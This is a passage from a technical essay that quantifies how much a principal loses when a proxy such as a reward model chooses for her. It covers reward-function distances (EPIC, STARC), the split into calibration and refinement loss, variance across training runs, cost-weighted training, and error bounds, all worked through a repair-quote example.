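Suppose a year of guarantee is worth $300 to the owner, but the assistant values it at $800. Suppose also that the differences between bids in price and guarantee length are independent and normal, with standard deviations of $500 and one year. The standard deviation of the true difference in value is then √(500² + 300²) = $583, and that of the proxy difference is √(500² + 800²) = $943. Their covariance is 500² + 300 × 800 = 490,000, so ρ is 490,000/(583 × 943), or 0.89. The assistant picks the wrong bid 15 percent of the time and loses 5.5 percent of the stakes, about $25 per choice. If all contractors offered the same guarantee, the owner would lose nothing by using this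 assistant, so ρ depends on the choices that arise as well as on the two sets of weights.

### Rare errors with large stakes

The errors cluster near ties in the normal case partly because the proxy's errors are no larger in important choices than in trivial ones. A proxy can fail in the opposite way. Suppose it is right in 99 percent of choices, but the remaining 1 percent have 50 times the ordinary stake. The share of stakes lost is

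0.01 × 50 / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50) = 0.5/1.49,

or about 34 percent. In the normal case, a proxy would have to be wrong in 39 percent of choices to lose that much.

For any distribution, the share of stakes lost equals the error rate multiplied by the average stake of the wrong choices, divided by the average stake of all choices. The agreement rate, which is how often the proxy and the principal choose the same option, determines the error rate but not the two average stakes. Accuracy, the figure developers usually report for reward models, has the same limitation.

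A principal who knows how her stakes are distributed can use the agreement rate to calculate the most she can lose, by assuming that the proxy errs on the choices with the largest stakes. If the true differences between options are normally distributed around zero, choices more than z standard deviations from a tie account for exp(−z²/2) of the total stakes. The largest 1 percent of choices lie beyond z = 2.58 and account for 3.6 percent of the stakes, so a proxy that is right 99 percent of the time can lose at most 3.6 percent of the total.

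The ceiling is much less useful at lower agreement rates. A proxy that is wrong in 14.4 percent of choices with normal stakes loses 34 percent of the total stakes if its errors fall on the largest ones, and only 1.6 percent if they fall on the smallest. The normal formula gives 5 percent because it also assumes a particular relation between errors and stakes. When a few choices hold much of the total, as in the example with the 50-fold stakes, a proxy can agree 99 percent of the time and still lose a third of the total.

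So the proxy with the higher agreement rate isn't always the better delegate. Agreement on observed choices also doesn't show whether the proxy correctly ranks options that were never in contention. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C, while her agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. As long as A is available, the agent does exactly what she wants. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the outcome she likes least.

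### Sets of acceptable gambles

The same calculation works if we start from the decisions a person would accept, without assigning weights to features. Konek developed this approach in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023) to grade forecasters who give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. He represents a forecaster's opinions by the set of gambles she judges acceptable. If her probabilities are p and g lists a gamble's payoffs in each state, the gamble's expected payoff is p·g, and she accepts the gamble if p·g is at least zero. The payoffs therefore act as features and the probabilities as weights.

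Herrmann and colleagues adapted their loss formula from Konek's, which also adds up the mistakes someone makes in accepting or refusing gambles, judged in hindsight. Konek calls the gambles that don't lose money in the actual state the ideal set. He starts with a general penalty for each mistake instead of the amount at stake.

He assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to the payoffs, depends only on the payoff in the actual state, and doesn't change when the states are relabeled. If the penalty also varies smoothly, these assumptions imply that it is a constant times the size of the payoff.

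The smoothness requirement makes a dollar lost by accepting a losing gamble count the same as a dollar missed by refusing a winning one. In a later example, Konek drops the requirement and lets the lost dollar count more. If it counted twice as much, the principal would want her delegate to refuse any gamble whose expected gains were less than twice its expected losses.

Konek proves that, with equal penalties, someone with probabilities p expects the set of gambles she accepts to have a lower loss than any other set. The expected extra loss from another set is the total of p·g over gambles g that she accepts but the other set leaves out, plus the total of |p·g| over gambles that she refuses but the other set includes.

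For example, a gamble might pay $5 if it rains and lose $3 if it doesn't, when the chance of rain is one half. Refusing it misses the $5 gain if it rains but avoids the $3 loss if it doesn't, so the expected cost of refusing is 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $3 = $1, which is p·g. Adding such costs over all the disputed gambles gives the same quantity as D(w, v), with probabilities in place of weights.

One of Konek's examples also contains the normal formula. A gamble's payoffs in the three possible states are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation 5. When state i occurs, the loss is proportional to 1 − pᵢ/‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The ratio pᵢ/‖p‖ is the correlation between a gamble's actual payoff and its expected payoff, so it corresponds to ρ. Konek prints the constant of proportionality as 5/2π, whereas the normal calculation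 gives 5/√(2π), but the difference doesn't affect which forecast does better. A forecaster who gives the three states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.03 if the first occurs and 1.75 if either of the others occurs.

In Konek's version, different sets reflect different beliefs. Payoffs are already in units of utility, and nobody's utilities count as mistaken. *IP Scoring Rules* (Konek and Levinstein, 2022) describes the ideal set as the preferences of a fully informed agent given your utilities, whatever they are. In delegation, the delegate's utilities may differ from the principal's, so Herrmann and colleagues let the delegate accept a gamble when its expected utility is at least zero by the delegate's own beliefs and values. The principal's utilities still determine the size of each loss.

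A delegate's set can then have a shape that no weights would produce. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a delegate named Bob values a payoff of x dollars at x/√|x|, so he values a gain of $400 at 20 and a loss of $400 at −20. He is offered a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, one that loses $400 and two that each pay $190. Bob values these outcomes at −20, 13.8 and 13.8, which add up to 7.6, so he accepts. The principal, who values money at face value, has an expected loss of about $6.67.

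Bob would also accept the two similar gambles that put the $400 loss in the second or third state. Anyone who took all three would lose $20 for certain. Konek calls a set of gambles coherent only if the sum of any two gambles in it is also in it, and Bob's set fails this test. We can still calculate the set's loss the same way, by adding up what the principal loses on each gamble that Bob wrongly accepts or refuses.

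### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward at each step. Researchers have developed ways to measure how much two reward functions differ, so they can predict what happens when an agent trains on the wrong one. They judge the result by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) earns than another policy would have.

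Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two reward functions. EPIC first removes potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and in effect subtracts it when the agent leaves. Such bonuses can make two reward functions look very different without changing the best policy. EPIC then samples possible steps from a chosen "coverage" distribution, computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2).

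The square of the EPIC distance is (1 − ρ)/2, which is also the share of stakes lost in the normal case. The two correlations are the same if each choice is between two steps drawn independently from the coverage distribution, because taking the difference between independent draws doesn't change the correlation. If the adjusted rewards are also jointly normal and measure what the principal cares about, an EPIC distance of 0.22 means losing 5 percent of the stakes.

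Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, define alignment as 1 minus half the distance between two utility functions after shifting and rescaling each to a standard form. If the standard form has mean zero and unit variance, and distance is the root mean square difference, half the distance is again √((1 − ρ)/2). They recommend measuring distance over a distribution that covers every possible outcome, because the outcomes agents reach also depend on their abilities. A principal estimating her own loss instead wants a distribution that matches the choices she will face.

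The square root in EPIC ensures that the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. A developer can therefore build a good reference model once and compare new models with it. This rule doesn't hold for shares of stakes. In the normal case, if a reference model loses 5 percent measured by the true utility and a new model loses 5 percent measured by the reference, the new model can lose as much as 19 percent measured by the true utility.

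EPIC ignores the scale of both reward functions, so it can't give a loss in dollars. It also ignores constants added to every reward, which is reasonable for an agent that has to keep acting but not for an owner who can turn down a quote. The assistant that undervalued every repair by $3,000 cost the owner $450 per quote, although its values correlate perfectly with hers, so √((1 − ρ)/2) is zero.

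In return, Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret when an agent follows the best policy for the wrong reward function. The limit is

16 K ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function, γ is the discount applied to each later step, and K is how much more often the two best policies take any step than the coverage distribution samples it. With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000. The limit does guarantee that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but for a typical trained model it may be far too loose to use.

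The factor K is there because EPIC can miss errors in places that are rare in the coverage distribution. To test this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage for an agent that must find its way around a wall. Mirage matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. When the coverage distribution came from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, about half that of a reward function learned by regression. But agents trained on Mirage scored an average of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for those trained on the learned function. With a broader coverage distribution that mixed random movement with an expert's routes, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

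In *STARC* (STAndardised Reward Comparison), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance removes potential shaping and rescales the rewards. It also ignores how reward is divided among an action's possible results, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Computing that average requires the probabilities of the results, or at least samples of the results, so the distance applies to a particular environment. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

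Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on the true return lost by switching from one policy to another that the proxy rates at least as high. The loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the range of true returns (the best policy's minus the worst's). They also prove that there is always such a pair of policies for which the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A large STARC distance is therefore evidence that some switch the proxy approves would cause a large loss relative to that range. EPIC has no upper limit of this form because its limit depends on the size of the reward function, which shaping can make very large without affecting the range of returns.

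The experiments favor STARC more modestly. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the STARC distance most similar to it had a correlation of 0.856. Estimates from samples can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71.

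STARC's limits concern the worst pair of policies, whereas the expected loss is an average over the choices a delegate makes. The four pairs of bids show how much the two can differ. Suppose one policy makes the owner's preferred choice in every pair and another always makes the opposite choice. The first is better for her by $250 per choice, the whole of her stakes. Yet the assistant's weights rate the two policies equally, because the proxy values of the A bids each policy accepts add up to $300. An assistant that picks the higher-rated bid each time follows neither policy, and it loses her $75.

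The worst case matters to a developer who trains an agent with the proxy, because training may stop at any policy the proxy rates well. An owner who only needs someone to choose between ordinary bids can use the $75 figure, provided future bids follow the same distribution as past ones.

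## Splitting the loss into parts that call for different remedies

Two assistants that each lose an owner $250 per quote may need different fixes. One may only need its valuations lowered, while the other may lack facts about the building or may have learned from people whose priorities differ from the owner's. The owner therefore has to split the total loss into parts before she can choose a remedy.

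### Correcting a score and learning more

Suppose the building needs two kinds of repair, one worth $5,000 to the owner and the other $9,000. They are equally common, and the assistant values both at $8,000. With quotes evenly spread from $0 to $10,000, D(x, y) is (x − y)²/20,000. The assistant therefore loses $450 per quote on the first kind and $50 on the second, or $250 on average.

A repair that the assistant values at $8,000 is worth $7,000 on average. If the owner has the assistant treat $8,000 as $7,000, the assistant still loses $200 per quote on each kind. The correction saves $50, which is the calibration loss. The other $200 is the refinement loss, which remains because the assistant still gives both kinds the same value.

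The split works for any distribution of quotes. Take all the cases with proxy value y, and let c be their average true value. For any three numbers x, c and y,

D(x, y) = D(x, c) + D(c, y) + (x − c)(φ′(c) − φ′(y)).

To check this, write out D(x, c) + D(c, y) from the definition of the Bregman divergence. The two φ(c) terms cancel, leaving

φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(c)(x − c) − φ′(y)(c − y).

D(x, y) is the same expression with φ′(y)(x − c) in place of φ′(c)(x − c), so the difference is (x − c)(φ′(c) − φ′(y)).

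Now average over the cases that share the score y. Only x varies among them, and x − c averages to zero, so the last term disappears:

average of D(x, y) = D(c, y) + average of D(x, c).

The first part is the calibration loss and the second is the refinement loss. No corrected score can do better than c, because any other score y′ would add D(c, y′).

This derivation uses the same φ for every case with a given score, so it assumes that quotes have the same distribution for both kinds of repair. If contractors charge more for the $9,000 kind, a high quote is evidence that the repair is of that kind. The owner could then do better by considering the quote and the score together than by using any fixed correction.

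If no quote falls between $7,000 and $8,000, the correction saves nothing. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make the same point about medical risk scores, which need to be accurate only around the thresholds doctors might use.

To reduce the refinement loss, the assistant needs to distinguish the two kinds of repair. An inspection that revealed the kind would save the full $200 per quote, but the owner doesn't need one when the quote is below $5,000, which is a good price for either kind, or above $9,000, which is too high for both. Between those prices, the value of an inspection rises from zero at $5,000 to $1,000 at $7,000, then falls back to zero at $9,000. A $300 inspection is worth buying only for quotes between $5,600 and $8,400.

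She should first check whether the assistant already has the information. If the work order lists one kind as roofing and the other as plumbing, a separate correction for each would remove the whole $250 at no cost. Similarly, if a reward model's scores are shifted by a different amount for each prompt, a correction based on the score alone can't remove those shifts, but one that also uses the prompt may be able to. How the loss divides into calibration loss and refinement loss therefore depends on what information the correction is allowed to use.

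Flores and colleagues apply the split to a score that predicts which hospital patients will die. The score's ranking was noticeably more accurate for Black patients than for white patients by a common measure, the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived. The split confirmed that the score more sharply separated Black patients who died from those who survived, but it also showed that the score was badly miscalibrated for Black patients. For white patients, the calibration loss was close to zero. The ranking measure can't detect miscalibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. The sample contained few deaths among Black patients, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the score.

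A hospital knows whether a patient died but never observes the patient's true risk, so its measured loss includes a further part due to facts that nobody could have known. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) write the expected penalty under a proper score as a Bregman divergence plus a "generalized entropy" term, which is the penalty that even a forecaster who reports the true probability should expect to incur. Similarly, the owner whose repair was equally likely to be worth $4,000 or $8,000 lost $200 in hindsight by using her own correct average. An estimate of refinement loss based on outcomes includes this kind of loss, so a large estimate doesn't prove that an inspection would help.

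### Wrongful yeses and wrongful noes

We can also divide the loss by the direction of the mistake. If the proxy value is above the true value, the assistant can only err by accepting a quote the owner would refuse. If it is below, the assistant can only err by refusing one she would accept. The losses for the two kinds of repair are as follows.

| Value the assistant uses | Loss from wrongful yeses | Loss from wrongful noes | Total per quote |
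|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 for both kinds | $225 | $25 | $250 |
| $7,000 for both kinds | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $5,000 and $9,000, after an inspection | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The correction to $7,000 reduces the total loss but quadruples the loss from wrongful refusals. An owner who judged the change by tenants' complaints about refused repairs would think it had made the assistant worse.

The direction also affects which decisions are worth reviewing. With the $8,000 valuation, all the wrongful yeses occur at quotes between $5,000 and $8,000. The owner could avoid $225 of the $250 loss by checking those 30 percent of quotes herself. Checking the refusals would save at most $25.

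Wrongful refusals are harder to find. The owner can inspect a finished repair and judge what it was worth, but a refused repair leaves nothing to inspect. If she audits only completed work, she will miss a tenth of the loss before the correction and half of it afterwards. To estimate the rest, she has to value a random sample of the repairs the assistant refused.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong values

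An assistant can overvalue a repair for two reasons. It may have the facts wrong, for example by expecting a new boiler to last longer than it will. Or it may have the facts right but care more than the owner does about something, such as how quiet the boiler is.

Let x be the true value of the repair, and let z be the estimate of a delegate that has the owner's values but only the assistant's information. The identity used for calibration holds for any three numbers, so we can put z in the middle:

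D(x, y) = D(x, z) + D(z, y) + (x − z)(φ′(z) − φ′(y)).

The first term is the loss from wrong or missing beliefs alone, and the second is the loss from wrong values alone. The third is a cross term that depends on how the two errors combine.

Suppose the boiler is worth $6,000 to the owner. The assistant overestimates how long it will last, so a delegate with her values and the assistant's information would value it at $7,000. The assistant also gives too little weight to noise, which brings its valuation back to $6,000. Each error alone would cost $50 per quote. Since φ′ is the probability that a quote falls below a given value, the cross term is (6,000 − 7,000) × (0.7 − 0.6) = −$100, which cancels the two $50 losses and makes the total loss zero.

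If the assistant cared too much about noise instead, it would value the boiler at $8,000. The two separate parts would still be $50 each, but the cross term would be +$100, for a total of $200. Removing either error would reduce the loss by $150. When the errors cancel, however, removing only one of them raises the loss from zero to $50. A developer who corrects a reward model's values should therefore test the whole system again, even if the correction is certainly right.

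The cross term averages to zero if the estimate z is right on average given the assistant's information and the proxy value y contains no further information about x. Then, among cases with the same z and y, x − z averages to zero while φ′(z) − φ′(y) stays fixed. Herrmann and colleagues' example of Bob and the box meets both conditions, which is why the two parts of his loss added up to the total.

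The first condition fails if the assistant's beliefs are biased, for instance if it routinely expects boilers to last too long. The second can fail if the people who labeled the training data knew something that z leaves out. For example, they might have learned to discount claims about durability, and a reward model trained on their choices would then have a lower y whenever such claims were likely to be false.

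A neural network combines beliefs and values in a single score, so z has to be estimated separately. One way is to show the owner a sample of cases, giving her exactly the information the assistant had, and ask what each repair is worth to her. Her answers estimate z. She can then learn the full facts and answer again to estimate x. This works only if she reasons well from partial information, because any mistakes she makes will look like gaps in the assistant's information.

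If most of the loss comes from the assistant's beliefs, the assistant needs better records or more inspections. If it comes from the assistant's values, neither more facts nor more comparisons from the same labelers will remove it. The developer needs labels that reflect the owner's priorities, or an explicit value for the feature that the assistant misvalues.

### Differences between training runs

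Part of a reward model's error comes from chance. Training starts from random settings and uses a limited sample of comparisons, so a second run would give somewhat different scores. Suppose one run values the $6,000 repair at $7,000 and another values it at $9,000. The losses are $50 and $450, an average of $250. Averaging the two values first would give $8,000 and a loss of $200.

The $200 is the bias part of the loss and the $50 that averaging saves is the variance part. To find them for any distribution of quotes, let Y be the value from a random run and let a be the central value that we compare the runs with. The same identity gives

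D(x, Y) = D(x, a) + D(a, Y) + (x − a)(φ′(a) − φ′(Y)).

This time x and a are fixed while Y varies. The last term averages to zero if φ′(a) equals the average of φ′(Y), and what remains is

average of D(x, Y) = D(x, a) + average of D(a, Y).

Since φ′(Y) is the share of quotes that a run would approve, a is the value whose approval rate equals the average approval rate of the runs. If the quotes are evenly spread, a is the ordinary average. Alamri and colleagues explain why the order of the arguments in D matters. The right center is the ordinary average when the varying quantity comes first, as the true values do in the calibration split, but we have to average through φ′ when it comes second.

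Using the ordinary average in the wrong place can increase the loss. Suppose quotes for the $6,000 repair are evenly spread between $7,000 and $8,000, and two runs value it at $6,900 and $9,100. The first refuses every quote and loses nothing, while the second accepts every quote and loses $1,500 per quote on average. The average loss across the two runs is $750. The ordinary average of their values is $8,000, which also accepts every quote and loses $1,500. The runs' approval rates are 0 and 1, which average to one half, so the right center is $7,500, which accepts half the quotes and loses $625.

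For log loss, φ′(t) is the logarithm of the odds t/(1 − t). Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are already log odds, so averaging the raw scores of several runs gives the right center. If the predicted chance that a person will prefer one response is 50 percent in one run and 99 percent in another, averaging the log odds gives 91 percent, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 74.5 percent.

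With evenly spread quotes and independent errors, averaging K runs divides the variance part by K, so four runs would cut a $50 variance loss to $12.50. But runs that share data tend to make similar errors. If the correlation between their errors is r, the variance part that remains is

$50 × (r + (1 − r)/K).

With a correlation of 0.6, four runs leave $35, and no number of runs can reduce the loss below $30.

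Averaging over runs does not remove an error that every run makes. If the labelers all overvalue long answers, every model trained on their choices will tend to do the same. Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what changed between the runs. An error caused by which comparisons happened to be drawn is part of the bias if the runs differ only in their random starting point, but part of the variance if each run uses a fresh sample.

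The variance part is easier to measure than the bias because D(a, Y) doesn't involve the true value. An owner can calculate the variance part from the disagreement between runs, but to find the bias she has to know what the repairs are worth to her. So close agreement between five reward models is weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Where to put the costs of errors

When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a developer can account for this during training or afterwards. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight in the training loss, or train the model to estimate ordinary probabilities and then flag any case whose probability is above 1 percent.

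Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs of animals, plants and other objects. They used a conventional image-recognition network for 91,324 X-rays and a transformer for the photographs. In each test they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and trained five models by each method. For the models trained without weights, they adjusted the predictions afterwards. With only two classes, the adjustment turns a probability q into

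99q / (99q + 1 − q),

which is the report that minimizes the weighted loss if q is correct. They then scored both methods by the weighted loss on images that the models hadn't trained on. They also calculated the utility of the final classifications, which counts a correct answer on the favored class 99 times as much.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs applied afterwards | Utility, costs in training | Utility, costs applied afterwards |
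|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Models trained with the weights had a higher average weighted loss in every test than models trained without them, even though they had been trained on that loss. In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five models trained without weights did better than the best of the five trained with them. The differences in utility were smaller, and in two tests there was none. The models trained without weights still needed their predictions adjusted for the costs. For pneumonia, they did worse than the weighted models when this adjustment was skipped.

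Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two parts of training, learning to tell images apart and setting the probability to report. The weights correct the reported probability but can weaken the incentive to learn. If an image has a 10 percent chance of showing pneumonia, the best report under the weighted loss is 92 percent, and if the chance is 50 percent, the best report is 99 percent. A model that reports a high probability for both incurs little loss, so it gains little by learning to tell them apart.

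On this account, the weights would remove a calibration loss but increase the refinement loss, when a formula could have removed the same calibration loss without that increase. The account is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Autor and colleagues scored the weighted models' predictions without first recalibrating them, so some of the gap could be calibration loss.

Chance may also play a part. Only 0.3 percent of the training images, about 190 X-rays, showed pneumonia, but the weights gave them nearly a quarter of the total influence. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They reject it because, if it were true, unweighted models should do better even without adjustment. But unadjusted predictions are on the wrong scale for the weighted loss, so their poor score is weak evidence about how much those models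 had learned.

The harm may also be smaller for yes-or-no decisions. In earlier work, three of the same researchers trained models only to predict whether an X-ray showed pneumonia and found a statistically significant but economically small effect. The larger effects in the new experiments come from models that chose among many classes.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks when applying the costs after training is better than adding them to the training loss, for every possible decision about a yes-or-no event. He treats training as a trade-off between a lower expected loss and the effort of learning finer distinctions. His theorem's two main conditions are that adding the costs to the training loss reduces the reward for finer distinctions at every level of probability, and that one of the two trained models is at least as informative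 as the other.

Under these conditions, training with the costs produces calibrated probabilities that lie closer to their average. Suppose a model trained without the costs sorts cases into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, while one trained with them forms groups with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. If the threshold for acting is 0.6, the first model's 0.7 group exceeds it, but neither of the second model's groups does. Recalibration can't help the second model because its probabilities are already correct for the groups it has formed. If it had formed the same groups as the first model but reported their probabilities as 0.45 and 0.55, a simple correction would have restored them to 0.3 and 0.7.

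For any one action, the expected payoff is a straight line in the probability of the event. A person who picks the best action gets the highest of these lines at each probability, which makes their expected payoff a convex function. Spreading the probabilities further from their average can't lower the average of a convex function, so the first model, which is more informative, is at least as good for every decision.

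Gans points out that the first condition can fail for the weighted log loss that Autor and colleagues used. If w₁ is the weight on cases where the event happens and w₀ the weight on the rest, his formula implies that weighting multiplies the importance of each threshold t by

w₀w₁ / ((1 − t)w₀ + t w₁).

Suppose the weights are in the ratio 99 to 1 and average 1, so that w₁ is 1.98 and w₀ is 0.02. The factor is then 0.04 at a threshold of 50 percent, 1 at 1 percent, and close to 2 near zero. Weighted training would therefore reward finer distinctions less than unweighted training does above 1 percent, but more below it. Only 0.3 percent of the images show pneumonia, so many images probably have a probability below 1 percent, and Gans's theorem doesn't by itself explain the pneumonia result.

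Weighting also shifts the emphasis toward the low thresholds where the decision is made, so it may still help the simple models that Buja and colleagues had in mind. The X-ray and photograph experiments used far more flexible networks, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

Gans finds another exception when a person has to use the predictions. He cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments, even though they knew the probabilities were well calibrated. In his model, a more informative prediction takes more attention to use, so building the costs into training is better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. If it saves the user from processing 0.2 bits per case but makes each decision $3 worse, it is better only when processing a bit costs the user more than $15.

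A reward model that approves or rejects answers automatically has no such user, because software can compare a score with a threshold using very little computation. Gans recommends training these models without the costs and setting the threshold afterwards, which also lets the principal change the threshold without retraining. Even when a person makes the final decision, a developer can often train the model this way and show the user a plain recommendation instead of a probability.

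## Bounding the loss when the true utility is only partly known

The formulas so far require the true value of every option, but an owner who knew all those values would have little use for a reward model. Usually she knows something weaker, such as how much the assistant's valuations can differ from her own. This can still be enough to put an upper limit on her expected loss.

### A limit on the proxy's error

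Let X be the true difference in value between saying yes and saying no, which is x − t for a repair quoted at t. Let Y be the same difference by the proxy utility, and suppose that X and Y are never more than ε apart. The proxy chooses wrongly only when X and Y have opposite signs. Zero then lies between them, so the stake |X| is no larger than the gap between X and Y, which is at most ε. Therefore

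expected loss ≤ ε × P(|X| ≤ ε).

The assistant values the $6,000 repair at $8,000, so ε is $2,000. If quotes are evenly spread from $0 to $10,000, 40 percent fall within $2,000 of the true value, so the expected loss is at most 0.4 × $2,000 = $800 per quote.

This counts every stake within the range as $2,000, although most are smaller. If the probability density of X is never above M, we can add up the stakes themselves:

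expected loss ≤ ∫ |s| M ds from −ε to ε = Mε².

Here M is 1/10,000, so the bound falls to $400. The actual loss is $200, half the bound, because the bound allows for mistakes on both sides of a tie, while an assistant that values the repair at $8,000 whatever the quote errs only on quotes between $6,000 and $8,000. An assistant that took a high price as a sign of quality could lose the full $400. For example, it might value the repair at $8,000 when the quote is above $6,000 and at $4,000 when the quote is below, and it would then be wrong about every quote between $4,000 and $8,000.

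If the assistant fixes its valuation before it sees the quote, it can decide wrongly only for quotes on one side of the true value, so the expected loss is at most ½Mε², or $200.

| What the owner knows, besides the $2,000 error limit | Most she can lose per quote |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 |
| 40 percent of quotes are within $2,000 of the true value | $800 |
| The density of quotes is never above 1/10,000 | $400 |
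| The same, and the valuation doesn't depend on the quote | $200 |

Developers report an average error more often than a maximum. An average is enough when the valuation doesn't depend on the quote. The loss on each repair is then at most ½M(x − y)², so the average loss is at most ½M times the mean squared error. If the root mean squared error is $200, the owner loses at most $2 per quote on average.

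If the valuation can depend on the quote, the same average error can do more harm. A wrong choice with stake |X| requires an error of at least |X|, so it uses up at least X² of the total squared error. Small stakes are therefore the most damaging place to spend a limited total. The worst proxy is perfect except near ties, where it errs just enough to reverse every choice with a stake below some amount a. If the mean squared error is σ² and the density is M, then

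σ² = ∫ s² M ds from −a to a = 2Ma³/3, and the expected loss is Ma².

With σ = $200 and M = 1/10,000, a is $843 and the loss is $71, about 35 times the $2 limit. The $71 loss also applies to choices between two bids with several features, unless the owner has reason to think the errors are unrelated to the stakes.

### How common near ties are

Both limits depend on how many choices are close to a tie. Researchers who study classification, the task of sorting cases into categories, describe this with the margin condition, often named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov. It requires constants C and α such that

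P(0 < |X| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0.

In classification, X is usually the probability of an event minus one half. Exact ties have no stake, so substituting the condition into the first bound gives

expected loss ≤ C ε^(1+α).

With α = 0, the condition restricts nothing, and the limit on the loss is proportional to the error. A density of at most M satisfies the condition with α = 1, which makes the limit proportional to the square of the error. With α = 2, near ties are even rarer, and halving the error cuts the limit to an eighth. In the extreme case, there are no near ties. For example, if every quote for the $6,000 repair is below $3,000 or above $9,000, a $2,000 error never changes the decision, so it causes no loss.

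The margin condition also affects how fast a delegate improves with more training data. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2005) studied "plug-in" classifiers, which estimate a probability and then compare it with a threshold, much as a developer does with a reward model's score. Earlier work had suggested that, under the margin condition, the excess loss could shrink no faster than 1/n with n training examples, and that plug-in classifiers generally learned more slowly than ones chosen to make the fewest mistakes on the training data. Audibert and Tsybakov disproved both conjectures by constructing plug-in classifiers whose excess loss shrinks faster than 1/n. The bound above helps explain how. If the estimation error shrinks as n^(−0.4) and α is 2, the bound shrinks as n^(−1.2).

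A principal can't assume that the density near zero is low. Contractors who have a fair idea of what a repair is worth to the owner will quote close to that amount. If quotes for the $6,000 repair are evenly spread between $5,800 and $6,200, the density is 1/400 and Mε² is $10,000, which is far too high a limit because no quote is more than $200 from the true value. She should instead go back a step and add up the stakes of all choices within ε of a tie, which gives a limit of $100 per quote. The assistant with the $8,000 valuation would lose $50 per quote on average, because it accepts every quote and half of them exceed the repair's value by an average of $100.

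### A range for the true value

For a single repair, the owner may find it easier to state a range than an error limit. Suppose she is sure only that the repair is worth between $5,000 and $7,000, and quotes are again evenly spread from $0 to $10,000. Moving the true value further from the proxy value puts more quotes in dispute and increases the loss on those already in dispute, so the expected loss grows. With a proxy value of $8,000, the expected loss is therefore between $50 (if the repair is worth $7,000) and $450 (if it is worth $5,000).

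She could also tell the assistant to use $6,000, which limits the loss to $50 wherever the true value lies in her range. Any other figure could lead to a larger loss at one end of the range. When quotes are not evenly spread, the safest figure is the one that gives the same loss at both ends.

Che and colleagues find the safest belief for someone who doesn't know how reliable her evidence is. In their simplest case, she starts with a belief of 50 percent and receives one signal from a source that could be anything from worthless to perfect, so the right belief after a favorable signal could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. Under squared error, the safest belief is 75 percent, which limits her regret to at most 1/16.

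More signals from the same source reduce this worst case, but Che and colleagues prove that it stays above zero even with unlimited data, because for any sample size there is a source weak enough to leave the sample inconclusive. If the source is informative, the decision-maker eventually learns the truth, but more slowly than someone who knew the source's quality. Their model has a single yes-or-no fact and a neutral starting belief in its simplest form, so it applies only loosely to reward models. Still, it suggests that collecting more comparisons from labelers of unknown reliability may not by itself give a principal a strong guarantee.

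### No knowledge of the thresholds

An owner who knows nothing about prices can still use the threshold integral to bound her loss. The loss on one repair is an average over possible prices, and no price can cost her more than |x − y|. For the $6,000 repair that limit is $2,000, and she would lose $1,999 if the contractor always quoted $7,999. Halving the error halves this limit, but it would cut the loss to a quarter if prices were evenly spread.

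The worst case is milder when different repairs all face the same price. Suppose their true values are evenly spread from $0 to $8,000 and the assistant overvalues each by $2,000. At a price of $5,000, the assistant wrongly accepts only repairs worth between $3,000 and $5,000. These are a quarter of the repairs, and the average loss on them is $1,000, so the owner loses an average of $250 per quote. No other price is worse. If the assistant overvalued each repair by $4,000, the worst price would cost her $1,000 per quote, so doubling the error quadruples the loss again. Only one of the two, prices or values, needs to be spread out for this to happen.

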